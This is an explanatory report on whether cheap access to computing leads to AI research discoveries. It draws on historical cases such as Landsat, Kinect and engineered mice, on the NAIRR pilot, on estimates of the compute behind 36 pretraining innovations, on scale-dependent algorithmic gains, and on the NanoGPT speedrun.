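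Weather forecasting is the clearest example of an idea that was impractical without computers. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation, but nobody made it practical until a team used a digital computer in 1950. References in papers that mentioned computers fit this pattern. The oldest reference was 1.3 years older than in comparable papers and had typically been neglected for longer. Later researchers also cited these papers more often as the origin of a concept or method, and less often for a factual finding. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that these fields had lacked computing rather than ideas.

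This is the best historical evidence that access to computing can lead to discovery as well as diffusion. It suggests cheap GPUs will help most where researchers already have ideas they can't afford to test. Many AI researchers have such ideas, but those in the CSET survey more often wanted to hire people than to buy compute. The shortage of compute in AI may therefore be less widespread than it was in, say, crystallography in 1950.

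The size of the change also matters. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times as fast as earlier machines. Eight rented H100s are at least as big a jump for a student who has only a laptop, but a modest improvement for a university group that already owns four A100s.

A more serious difference is that in the 1950s a university's mainframe was among the most powerful computers in the world, so a physicist who used one could do calculations that nobody had ever done. Today, others have thousands of times as much computing power as someone who rents eight H100s, so a study of mainframes can't show how much that person would discover.

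Some of a university's gain may also have come at other universities' expense. The number of authors in calculation-heavy subjects rose after installation, and researchers may have moved to be near a computer. *Powering Innovation* (Wang, Huynh and Tang, 2026) raises the same problem. It used difference-in-differences to study universities with high-performance computing platforms, which are much closer to today's GPU clusters. Access to a platform led to a statistically significant improvement in "innovation efficiency", or how well a university turns its resources into research, though such an improvement can still be small. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to platforms attracting leading researchers. A researcher who changes universities to use a cluster adds to the new university's output, but not necessarily to the field's.

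### Engineered mice

Cheaper access can also change who does research and what they study. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied research that used genetically engineered mice, which help biologists learn what particular genes do. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for making these mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics needed costly licences and had to send DuPont yearly reports on their research. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements did not cover mice made by other techniques, so those mice could serve as the comparison group.

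Biologists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so citations give a rough record of who used each mouse and for what. Murray and colleagues tracked citations to the papers on 2,171 mice, about a tenth of them covered by the agreements. They found that citations to the covered mice rose relative to the others after the agreements, and that most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and had more keywords that nobody had previously associated with the mouse.

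The type of new research depended on how hard the mice had been to get. Cre-lox mice had been scarce, and the agreements led to more basic research with them. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed separate licences to develop applications, and the agreements led to more applied research with those. Similarly, people who can already fine-tune AI models might use cheaper compute to build more applications, while those who have never been able to pretrain one might study pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because the approved supplier's mice were as good as anyone else's, while a small pretraining budget pays for only a small model.

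### Satellite images

Landsat is a US satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private company ran it, charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. When the government took it back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) used about 24,000 publications to study the effects of this change.

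Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good Landsat images than others. Cheaper images should help most where there are plenty of good ones to buy, so the researchers compared the well-covered blocks with the rest before and after images became cheaper in 1995. The number of papers about well-covered blocks rose about threefold relative to the others. The number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold, but the base was so low that this figure depends on a small number of papers. Results were similar when the researchers left out China, where science was growing quickly. Landsat papers also grew faster than other papers in the earth and environmental sciences.

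Researchers at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries gained the most. Newcomers, meaning teams in which nobody had published with Landsat data in the commercial period, studied 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had covered, compared with 1,965 for teams with an experienced member. Newcomers published more papers overall, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. They also introduced more new words per abstract, 2.49 compared with 1.73. One paper used Landsat images of Sichuan province in China to study a disease that freshwater snails spread. These comparisons between newcomers and experienced teams are descriptive and do not have the causal design of the main result.

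Studying a new region with a familiar method is more like spreading an existing technique than discovering a new one. The Landsat results therefore suggest that cheap access to computing will lead people to adapt models to more languages, regions and professions, but they are weaker evidence that it will produce better training methods.

The free sharing may have mattered more than the price cut. Once one scientist had bought an image, any number of others could use it, but two people can't use the same GPU-hour. Open-weight models and public datasets are therefore much more like Landsat images than rented GPUs are. Cheap GPUs and open models also depend on each other, because a free model is of limited use to someone who can't afford to train it further.

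### Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox 360 games console. Hackers soon released free software that connected it to ordinary computers. Until then, researchers had to write complicated programs to track movement in three dimensions from camera images. Kinect did this automatically, and few researchers could have planned for Kinect's release.

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) used difference-in-differences to study how the cheap motion sensor affected computer scientists and electrical engineers. They produced more, worked on more varied topics and moved further from their earlier work. The effects were stronger among people who had never published on motion sensing. One of these outsiders, who had worked on sound waves, began using sound and video to detect seizures in infants.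 In an earlier paper, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis found that the sensor partly replaced motion-sensing specialists in research teams. Specialists from other fields joined instead, often through generalists who knew something about both areas.

Kinect saved researchers skilled work as well as money, so it resembles PyTorch and Tinker more than a fall in GPU prices. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field was turning from how to capture motion to how to use it in areas such as robotics. A ready-made tool can therefore increase the variety of research while giving people less reason to improve the tool itself. If neural networks follow the same pattern, open models and simple training services will lead to many new applications, and researchers who study training methods will remain a minority.

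### Control of PyTorch

PyTorch, an open library, was free from the start. In September 2022 Meta transferred it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The move changed who controlled the library's development, but anyone could use and modify the code both before and after. By then, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), thousands of people had contributed to PyTorch and built more than 150,000 projects on it.

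Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, found that Meta contributed less to PyTorch after the move, while outside companies contributed more. The increase came from companies whose products complement PyTorch, especially chip makers. Companies that mainly use the library, such as cloud providers and application developers, did not noticeably increase their contributions.

Chip makers have a reason to contribute, because a chip that runs PyTorch badly is hard to sell. Their work could eventually give people with small budgets more kinds of chip to choose from. It might also weaken the hardware lottery a little, if ideas that run badly on Nvidia's GPUs run better on other chips. But the study provides evidence about who maintains a shared tool, and little evidence about whether more people train models or find better ways to train them.

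### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and reports that it has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. By July 2026, NSF had invited bids to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center, which would also open the resource to start-ups and small businesses.

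The pilot began with a modest amount of compute. CSET estimated in 2024 that the pilot's six original computing facilities had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s. Meta said it would have bought 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. Nearly nine-tenths of the pilot's capacity was in one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October.

NAIRR projects also had to share the machines with other users. CSET estimated that the projects received about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations of compute, excluding some hours that NSF had not yet assigned to a particular machine. That equals about 1.2 million H100-hours, which would cost about $3.2 million at $2.74 an hour. DeepSeek-V3's training run reportedly took more than twice as many GPU-hours.

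The supply has grown since then. Nvidia pledged $24 million worth of computing and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Purdue University used NAIRR money to add 84 H100s to its Anvil supercomputer. Running constantly, those chips would provide about 736,000 GPU-hours a year, more than half of CSET's estimate for the original pilot.

Demand is harder to judge, because NSF's overview gives the number of projects supported but not the number turned away. The number of projects also doesn't show the programme's effect. Suppose that 60 of the 600 projects produced a useful new method, but 50 of those groups would have succeeded anyway by finding GPUs elsewhere or testing the same idea on a smaller model. NAIRR would then be responsible for only 10 of the new methods. Comparing the 600 projects with rejected applicants would not isolate that effect either, because reviewers try to choose the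 best proposals, and those would probably have done better even without free compute.

Not all the projects were meant to improve AI. Anthropic, for example, offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. A project like that could be an excellent use of NAIRR without producing a new training method.

### How a lottery could measure the effect

A programme with more good applicants than it can support could measure its own effect at little extra cost. Reviewers would reject the weak proposals, then draw lots among the rest. Because only chance separates the winners from the losers, any difference between the two groups that is too large to be luck must come from the compute. NSF would have to follow the losers as carefully as the winners and decide in advance what counts as a discovery, which might reasonably be a new method that an independent group has confirmed.

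If NSF didn't want to choose projects at random, it could compare those that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it, since proposals with nearly equal scores should be similar in quality. This works only if NSF keeps the scores and applies a clear cut-off, and it measures the effect of support only on borderline projects. Google could use either method with TPU Research Cloud.

The main difficulty is that discoveries are rare. Suppose 10% of the losing groups produce a confirmed new method within three years, compared with 15% of the winners. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the lottery would need about 680 winners and 680 losers, more than all the projects NAIRR has supported so far. If compute doubled the success rate to 20%, about 200 of each would be enough. A smaller lottery could show much sooner whether access changes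 what researchers do, such as whether they train models from scratch, change topic or release code, because these outcomes are more common.

Groups that lost the lottery could also rent GPUs themselves. If 30% of them did and benefited as much as the winners, the measured effect would be 30% too small. The losers could learn from the winners' papers and code as well. That learning would shrink the measured gap between the two groups, even though it is one of the main ways a discovery made with free compute helps the rest of the field.

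## How much computing past discoveries needed, and at what scale they pay off

Papers that introduce training methods usually describe their experiments in enough detail to estimate what they would cost on GPUs rented today. Other studies measure how much compute each method saves at different scales. Both matter for small budgets, because one person with one machine may find a method that is worth far more to a company with thousands of machines.

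### The compute behind 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, including ablations, and the combined peak speed of the hardware.

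The table gives some of these estimates, with speed converted into H100s. The last column gives the cost of repeating the experiments at $2.74 an hour on H100s running at 40% of peak speed, which well-tuned pretraining code can reach.

| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s | Cost to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2015) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | $17 |
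| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | $76 |
| ZeRO (2019) | negligible | 50 | not comparable |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | $1,200 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10²³ | no figure | $200,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | 1.56 × 10²³ | no figure | $297,000 |

The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, uses a calculation called attention to let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Its inventors at Google trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight P100 GPUs, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

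FlashAttention performs the attention calculation in an order that moves less data to and from the chip's memory. The result is mathematically the same, so its developers only had to show that it made models faster. ZeRO divides a model's parameters, gradients and running averages among many GPUs, so no GPU needs a full copy. Testing it takes only a few training steps but requires a large cluster. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, but most of those nine needed a lot of hardware.

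Barnett concludes that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The hardware result is less certain because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure. Of those 23, 14 fit within eight H100s, one of them only just. Ten of the 13 without a figure took more than 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s at least 36 days. The true number is therefore between 14 and 27, depending partly on how long the researchers would have been willing to wait.

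Many outsiders today could afford to repeat any of the 14 innovations, since none would cost more than about $5,300. University researchers produced five of them, including FlashAttention and AdamW, but only two of the other 22.

The cost of the experiments has been rising, however. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost nearly doubled annually. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and the computing will cost $1.9 million at $2.74 per H100 per hour.

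Part of the growth in computing use may come from researchers using whatever hardware they have. Those with faster hardware also used more operations, and some could probably have managed with fewer.

Barnett is interested in compute caps, legal limits on how much computing power a person or company may own or use. Barnett infers from the catalogue that neither caps alone nor US restrictions on chip exports are likely to dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. Caps at the levels projected for 2028 might slow it, but those levels would be 10 to 100 times lower than what companies used for their largest models in 2025.

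### What the original papers leave out

The catalogue includes only successes, and papers rarely report the failed ideas and abandoned runs that preceded them, so the estimates understate the cost of the whole search. If researchers spent ten times as much as they reported, the Transformer would still have cost only $760 at today's prices, but multi-head latent attention would have cost about $3 million.

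A list of past discoveries also can't show the odds of success. If a thousand groups with eight GPUs each had looked for a better architecture and three had found one, the list would include three discoveries made with little computing and omit the 997 failures.

Many of the papers tested their ideas only on a small scale. Someone then had to show that the ideas still worked in large models, often at much greater expense. The estimates omit most of that later work, as well as the earlier research that each paper built on, methods that companies keep secret, and everything that happens after pretraining. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations in the catalogue for DeepSeek-V3.

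Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, including nine of the 14 that fit within eight H100s. The Transformer's inventors needed only one machine for the reported experiments, but they worked at Google, where they had expert colleagues, good software and the option of using more hardware if the idea looked promising. An outsider with the same machine might not have had the same chance of success.

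### Compute-equivalent gain

To know what a discovery is worth, researchers often calculate its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT define this gain as a function of compute. If an old method uses compute C, and a new one gets the same result with

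C / f(C)

then f(C) is the gain at that scale. If f is always 2, the new method halves the cost of every training run, from a student's to a large company's. If f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and the company saves a larger share of its compute than the student does.

The distinction affects estimates of how fast the field is improving. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula assumes that each passing year has the same effect as multiplying every model's parameters and data by fixed amounts. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that amounts to a reduction of about 22,000 times.

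Ho and colleagues prefer a formula in which a small model benefits as much from a year of progress as a large one. They also tried formulas in which different methods could improve at different rates with scale, and these fitted almost as well. The historical record alone therefore can't show whether progress has been equally fast at every scale.

### Small changes in small models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

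| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values (keeping them in a stable range) before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding, which tells the model where each token is | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two formulas for transforming values inside the network | 1.17 |
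| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains gives far too large a total. For the path from an LSTM (the leading kind of language model before the Transformer) to a modern Transformer, the product is 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the product is 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times.

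A likely reason is that people have adjusted the parts of a modern recipe to work together, so putting in one old part can do more harm than that part did in its original setting. This makes it hard to add up the results of many small projects. Ten improvements of 10% would make training 2.6 times as efficient if they multiplied perfectly, but the combined gain could be much smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 75.8 times for small models, including other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models. The older estimate was about 290 times larger.

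### Gains that grow with scale

They then compared Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, with at most 29 million parameters. For each family, they fitted the lowest loss at each amount of compute with

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. For the modern Transformer, α was 0.093 and A was 86.2. For the LSTM, α was 0.067 and A was 39.7.

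We can use these numbers to calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows roughly as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.4.

| Transformer's compute, in FLOP | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
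| 10¹⁵ | 6 times as much | experiments |
| 10¹⁶ | 15 times as much | about the limit of the experiments |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 times as much | extrapolation |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 times as much | extrapolation |

The last row uses the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. In their own reconstruction, they add the historical changes one at a time, for a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352.

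Another factor of 3.7 comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the model and its training data should grow at the same rate. The two recommendations give similar results at some smaller scales but different ones for large models. The Transformer and this rebalancing together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms so that successive multiplications add up. All other changes together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

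If this is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from using two discoveries at ever larger scales. The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline model. As companies use more compute, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

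### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The reconstruction depends on extending the curves four or five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Without holding that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The 3,360-fold figure is therefore very uncertain, although the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout.

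The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and comparatively little time on LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might fall less far behind. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 22,000-fold estimate, objects more generally in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales, where nobody has run this comparison.

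The 22,000-fold estimate is also uncertain. Companies with more compute may have better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and methods in historical data. Epoch AI cites a criticism by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. The remaining 6.5-fold gap between the two totals is therefore not strong evidence that the newer one is missing something.

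Better data could explain part of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with public recipes and datasets from each period between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer datasets gave a 12-fold gain and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. A 10¹⁹ FLOP run costs about $19 on rented H100s, so small groups can do this kind of work. But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also point out that many model improvements mainly keep large training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

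Mixture-of-experts models, however, may make scale-dependent changes even more important than the 88% figure implies. Gundlach and colleagues assume that these models give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP.

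### Cheap to find, more valuable at scale

Barnett's catalogue and the scaling experiments are compatible, because finding a method and getting its full benefit can take very different amounts of compute. The Transformer was already much better than its rivals on modest hardware, though large clusters later made the improvement much more valuable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates its early advantage from the training compute of translation systems reported in the original Transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-German system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while a small Transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, less than a twentieth as much. One H100 could now train that Transformer in under two and a half hours, for about $6.

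The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as many operations as the Transformer's. Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because they relied on small models, where details such as how to count parameters have a large effect. Of the two changes that dominate the reconstruction, an outsider could therefore have tested the Transformer, but the Chinchilla result took a large company's budget.

A method that is worse than its rivals at small scale is the hardest for an outsider to find. Suppose its gain is 0.4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1 at 10²⁰ and 6.3 at 10²⁴. Someone testing it with $2 runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find that it needs 2.5 times as much compute as the standard method, and would reasonably drop it. Even at 10²⁰ FLOP, or $190 a run, it would only match the standard method.

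Some methods may help only at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues tested several changes on small language models of two sizes. The changes they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The changes they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse, but models with these changes roughly matched the standard version as they grew. They did not test models large enough to show a clear benefit, but the result is a reason to be cautious about Hugging Face's rule that a change which hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one.

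Gains can also shrink as models grow. Muon, an optimizer that attracted attention for training small models quickly, had less of an advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters than at smaller sizes.

Scale dependence also changes what compute caps would do. Barnett asks whether researchers could still discover new methods under a cap. They probably could discover many, but the cap would prevent them from using those methods at the scale where they save the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have made training only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over a similar period. Forethought therefore argues that a fixed limit on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than earlier estimates implied, with less need to restrict research as well. If training runs keep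 growing, it expects the reverse, because large gains would become so obvious that restrictions on research could hardly stop people from finding them.

People with small budgets are in much the same position as researchers under a cap. If they publish a scale-dependent method, most of the savings go to the companies that can afford to run it at scale.

### Tests of whether small results transfer

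A small-scale gain can also disappear for reasons unrelated to scale. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and tested them on models of about 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in that codebase.

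Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. The six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. This suggests that many published gains depended on details of the original software, settings or tasks. But the team deliberately kept most settings the same for every method, so some changes may have failed for lack of tuning. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, did improve results, and Llama 3 later used both.

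*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with large ones, which the previous test did not do, but only over a narrow range. The team, at Tencent, tested 19 newer modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters and scored each model on 12 benchmarks. Each run took eight AI chips about 16 hours, which would cost about $350 at the H100 price. Only two modifications passed a strict statistical test that accounted for the number of comparisons, and they raised the average score by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points.

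One of those two, HybridNorm, then failed in the larger models with 3 billion parameters, where training broke down within the first 3,500 steps with all three seeds. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method, so better settings might have prevented this failure. The nine modifications that did finish training at 3 billion parameters all kept the direction of their effect, but the ranking of the ones that helped changed almost completely. At this range of sizes, small tests predicted fairly well whether a change would help, but they predicted poorly which change would help most and did not rule out a failed run in the larger model.

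Their results also show that judging methods by loss alone can be misleading. One change to the attention calculation raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points.

Predicting the exact loss of a large run is harder than predicting whether a change will help. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted formulas to short runs and used them to predict much longer ones at a scale of about a billion parameters. For one architecture, the longer run used about 130 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 in the longest of the short runs. The predictions were always too high, by about 1% on average, while every recipe tried finished within 1% of the best one. The formulas might still rank recipes correctly, because the errors all went in the same direction. However, the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best benchmark score.

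The most encouraging evidence for small budgets comes from *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), by Lourie, Cho and colleagues at Meta and New York University. They found that very small models give unreliable predictions largely because people tune them too little. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, then used the best result at each size to try to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters. They found no usable pattern with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size. A pattern appeared with 64, and the predictions were accurate with 256.

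Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An experimenter can therefore do most of the search for good settings on the smallest models, which train in under an hour on one GPU. Because small models are harder to tune, Gundlach and colleagues may have missed the best settings when they compared LSTMs and Transformers. They tried only eight learning rates at each size, though they started from settings that earlier researchers had recommended, which should work better than random ones.

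Lourie and colleagues applied their approach to a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle: whether to normalise values before or after each block of a Transformer. If a model's data grows in proportion to its parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much computing as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The whole comparison of more than 1,500 runs used about 4.6 times as much computing as a single run at a billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would cost about $1,100 on efficiently used H100s, though models this small usually leave much of a GPU idle.

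They found that normalising first works better, as the field had already concluded. Because they knew the accepted answer before they started, this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question would be. The answer for very large models also depended on whether they assumed the same irreducible loss for both designs. Under that assumption, normalising first stays ahead. If each design can have its own irreducible loss, normalising afterwards eventually wins, at sizes beyond those they tested. Separate samples of 128 small runs at each size gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss, so small experiments could not show which assumption was right.

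The approach works only for changes to the model, because a new dataset changes what a given loss means. Small groups that work on data have to use benchmarks instead, and many benchmarks give little signal for models this small.

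## Open training contests: the NanoGPT speedrun and Parameter Golf

Open training contests set everyone the same task on the same hardware and publish the code behind each improvement, so they leave an unusually detailed record of what people find with small amounts of compute. The NanoGPT speedrun began in May 2024 and is still running, and OpenAI ran Parameter Golf in the spring of 2026.

### Rules of the speedrun

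Contestants train a language model on eight H100s until its validation loss reaches 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The contest started from Andrej Karpathy's code for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. His run took 45 minutes to reach roughly the same loss.

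Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page from early 2025, lists three rules. Contestants can't change the training or validation text, or how it is split into tokens. They can't use extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. They must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss is 3.28 or lower. Everything else is allowed, including changing the model's size from the initial 124 million parameters.

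Short runs make this checking cheap. Suppose a recipe's true average loss is 3.279 and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.002. The contestant would need about 22 runs to pass the test. At three minutes per run and $2.74 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $24. Passing shows that the recipe reaches the target, but not which of its changes helped.

### From 45 minutes to under seven seconds

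| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's original run |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | A better learning rate and rotary position encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several newer architectural components |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for efficient attention calculations |
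| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Changes from six contributors |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many small changes to the model and the code |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | Many more small changes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | A bundle of changes, including less precise arithmetic and a large table of short token sequences |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints about the next token from a lookup table |

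By early 2025 the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's original run. It processed tokens only about 10% faster, so nearly all of the 15-fold speed-up came from learning more from each token. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and some people who followed the contest thought there were no improvements left to find.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest large improvement. The contest machine's CPUs had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training text. The network receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

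Networks rarely memorise passages that occur only a few times in the training text, and the hints are especially useful for these. On a group of such passages, including quotations from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss was 0.03 to 0.19. A loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the right token, and a loss of 0.1 to about 90%. Most of the total gain, however, came from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

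This record is hard to compare with the earlier ones because Brunborg's table covers nearly four times as much text as Karpathy's original run, while other contestants had been finding ways to train models on fewer and fewer tokens.

Brunborg also lists every record since January 2025, which gives some indication of whether the quality of ideas has a heavy tail. Excluding two timing adjustments, the list contains 76 improvements. The median improvement cut the time by about 1%. The last two cut it by 41% and 83%, and together they account for two-thirds of the total gain over that period on a log scale.

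The 41% record combined at least six changes, so no single exceptional idea explains it, even though the improvements appear to have a heavy tail. The list also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to determine how the best result improved with the number of trials. Before those two records, the list held 74 improvements, none larger than 8.1%, and a reader would reasonably have concluded that the tail was thin.

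### A contributor from outside the field

Much of the progress between July and October 2025 came from one person who had no job, teachers or colleagues in AI. In the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this contributor says they had studied language models in their spare time for six months. The table shows some changes from that period, with the time savings from Brunborg's list. The savings are approximate because several records included other small adjustments.

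| Change | Where it came from | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|
| Backout, which removes some of the early layers' output before the final prediction | The contributor, from another contestant's idea | 5.3 |
| Switching to FlashAttention 3 | Published software, which another contestant made easier to use | 4.8 |
| Changing how far back the model can look as training goes on | The contributor, adapting a published method called YaRN | 3.6 |
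| Updating the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) only every other step | The contributor | 1.8 |
| Smearing, which mixes each token with the one before it | The contributor | 1.1 |
| Polar Express, a more accurate version of one step in Muon | A published paper, which another contestant applied | 0.4 |

Smearing began with the observation that some of a Transformer's attention calculations end up doing little except looking at the previous token. Attention uses a lot of computation to do this. The contributor instead added a small share of the previous token's embedding directly to each token's own. The share was learned during training and averaged about 7%.

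Backout lets a Transformer subtract some of its early layers' output just before making a prediction. Those layers supply information to the later ones, but their output also counts directly towards the final prediction, where it may be unhelpful. After training, the model removed about half of what the first two-thirds of the layers had contributed.

The contributor tested many ideas quickly and spent little time guessing which would work. They also preferred studying the model's behaviour to reading papers, because people who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. For example, they noticed that the model perfectly predicted an odd web address the second time it appeared. Working out why led to a change in how much earlier text the model could use after training. This supports the optimists' argument that newcomers may look in different places. The contributor also valued the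 contest as a source of feedback, which people outside the field can rarely get.

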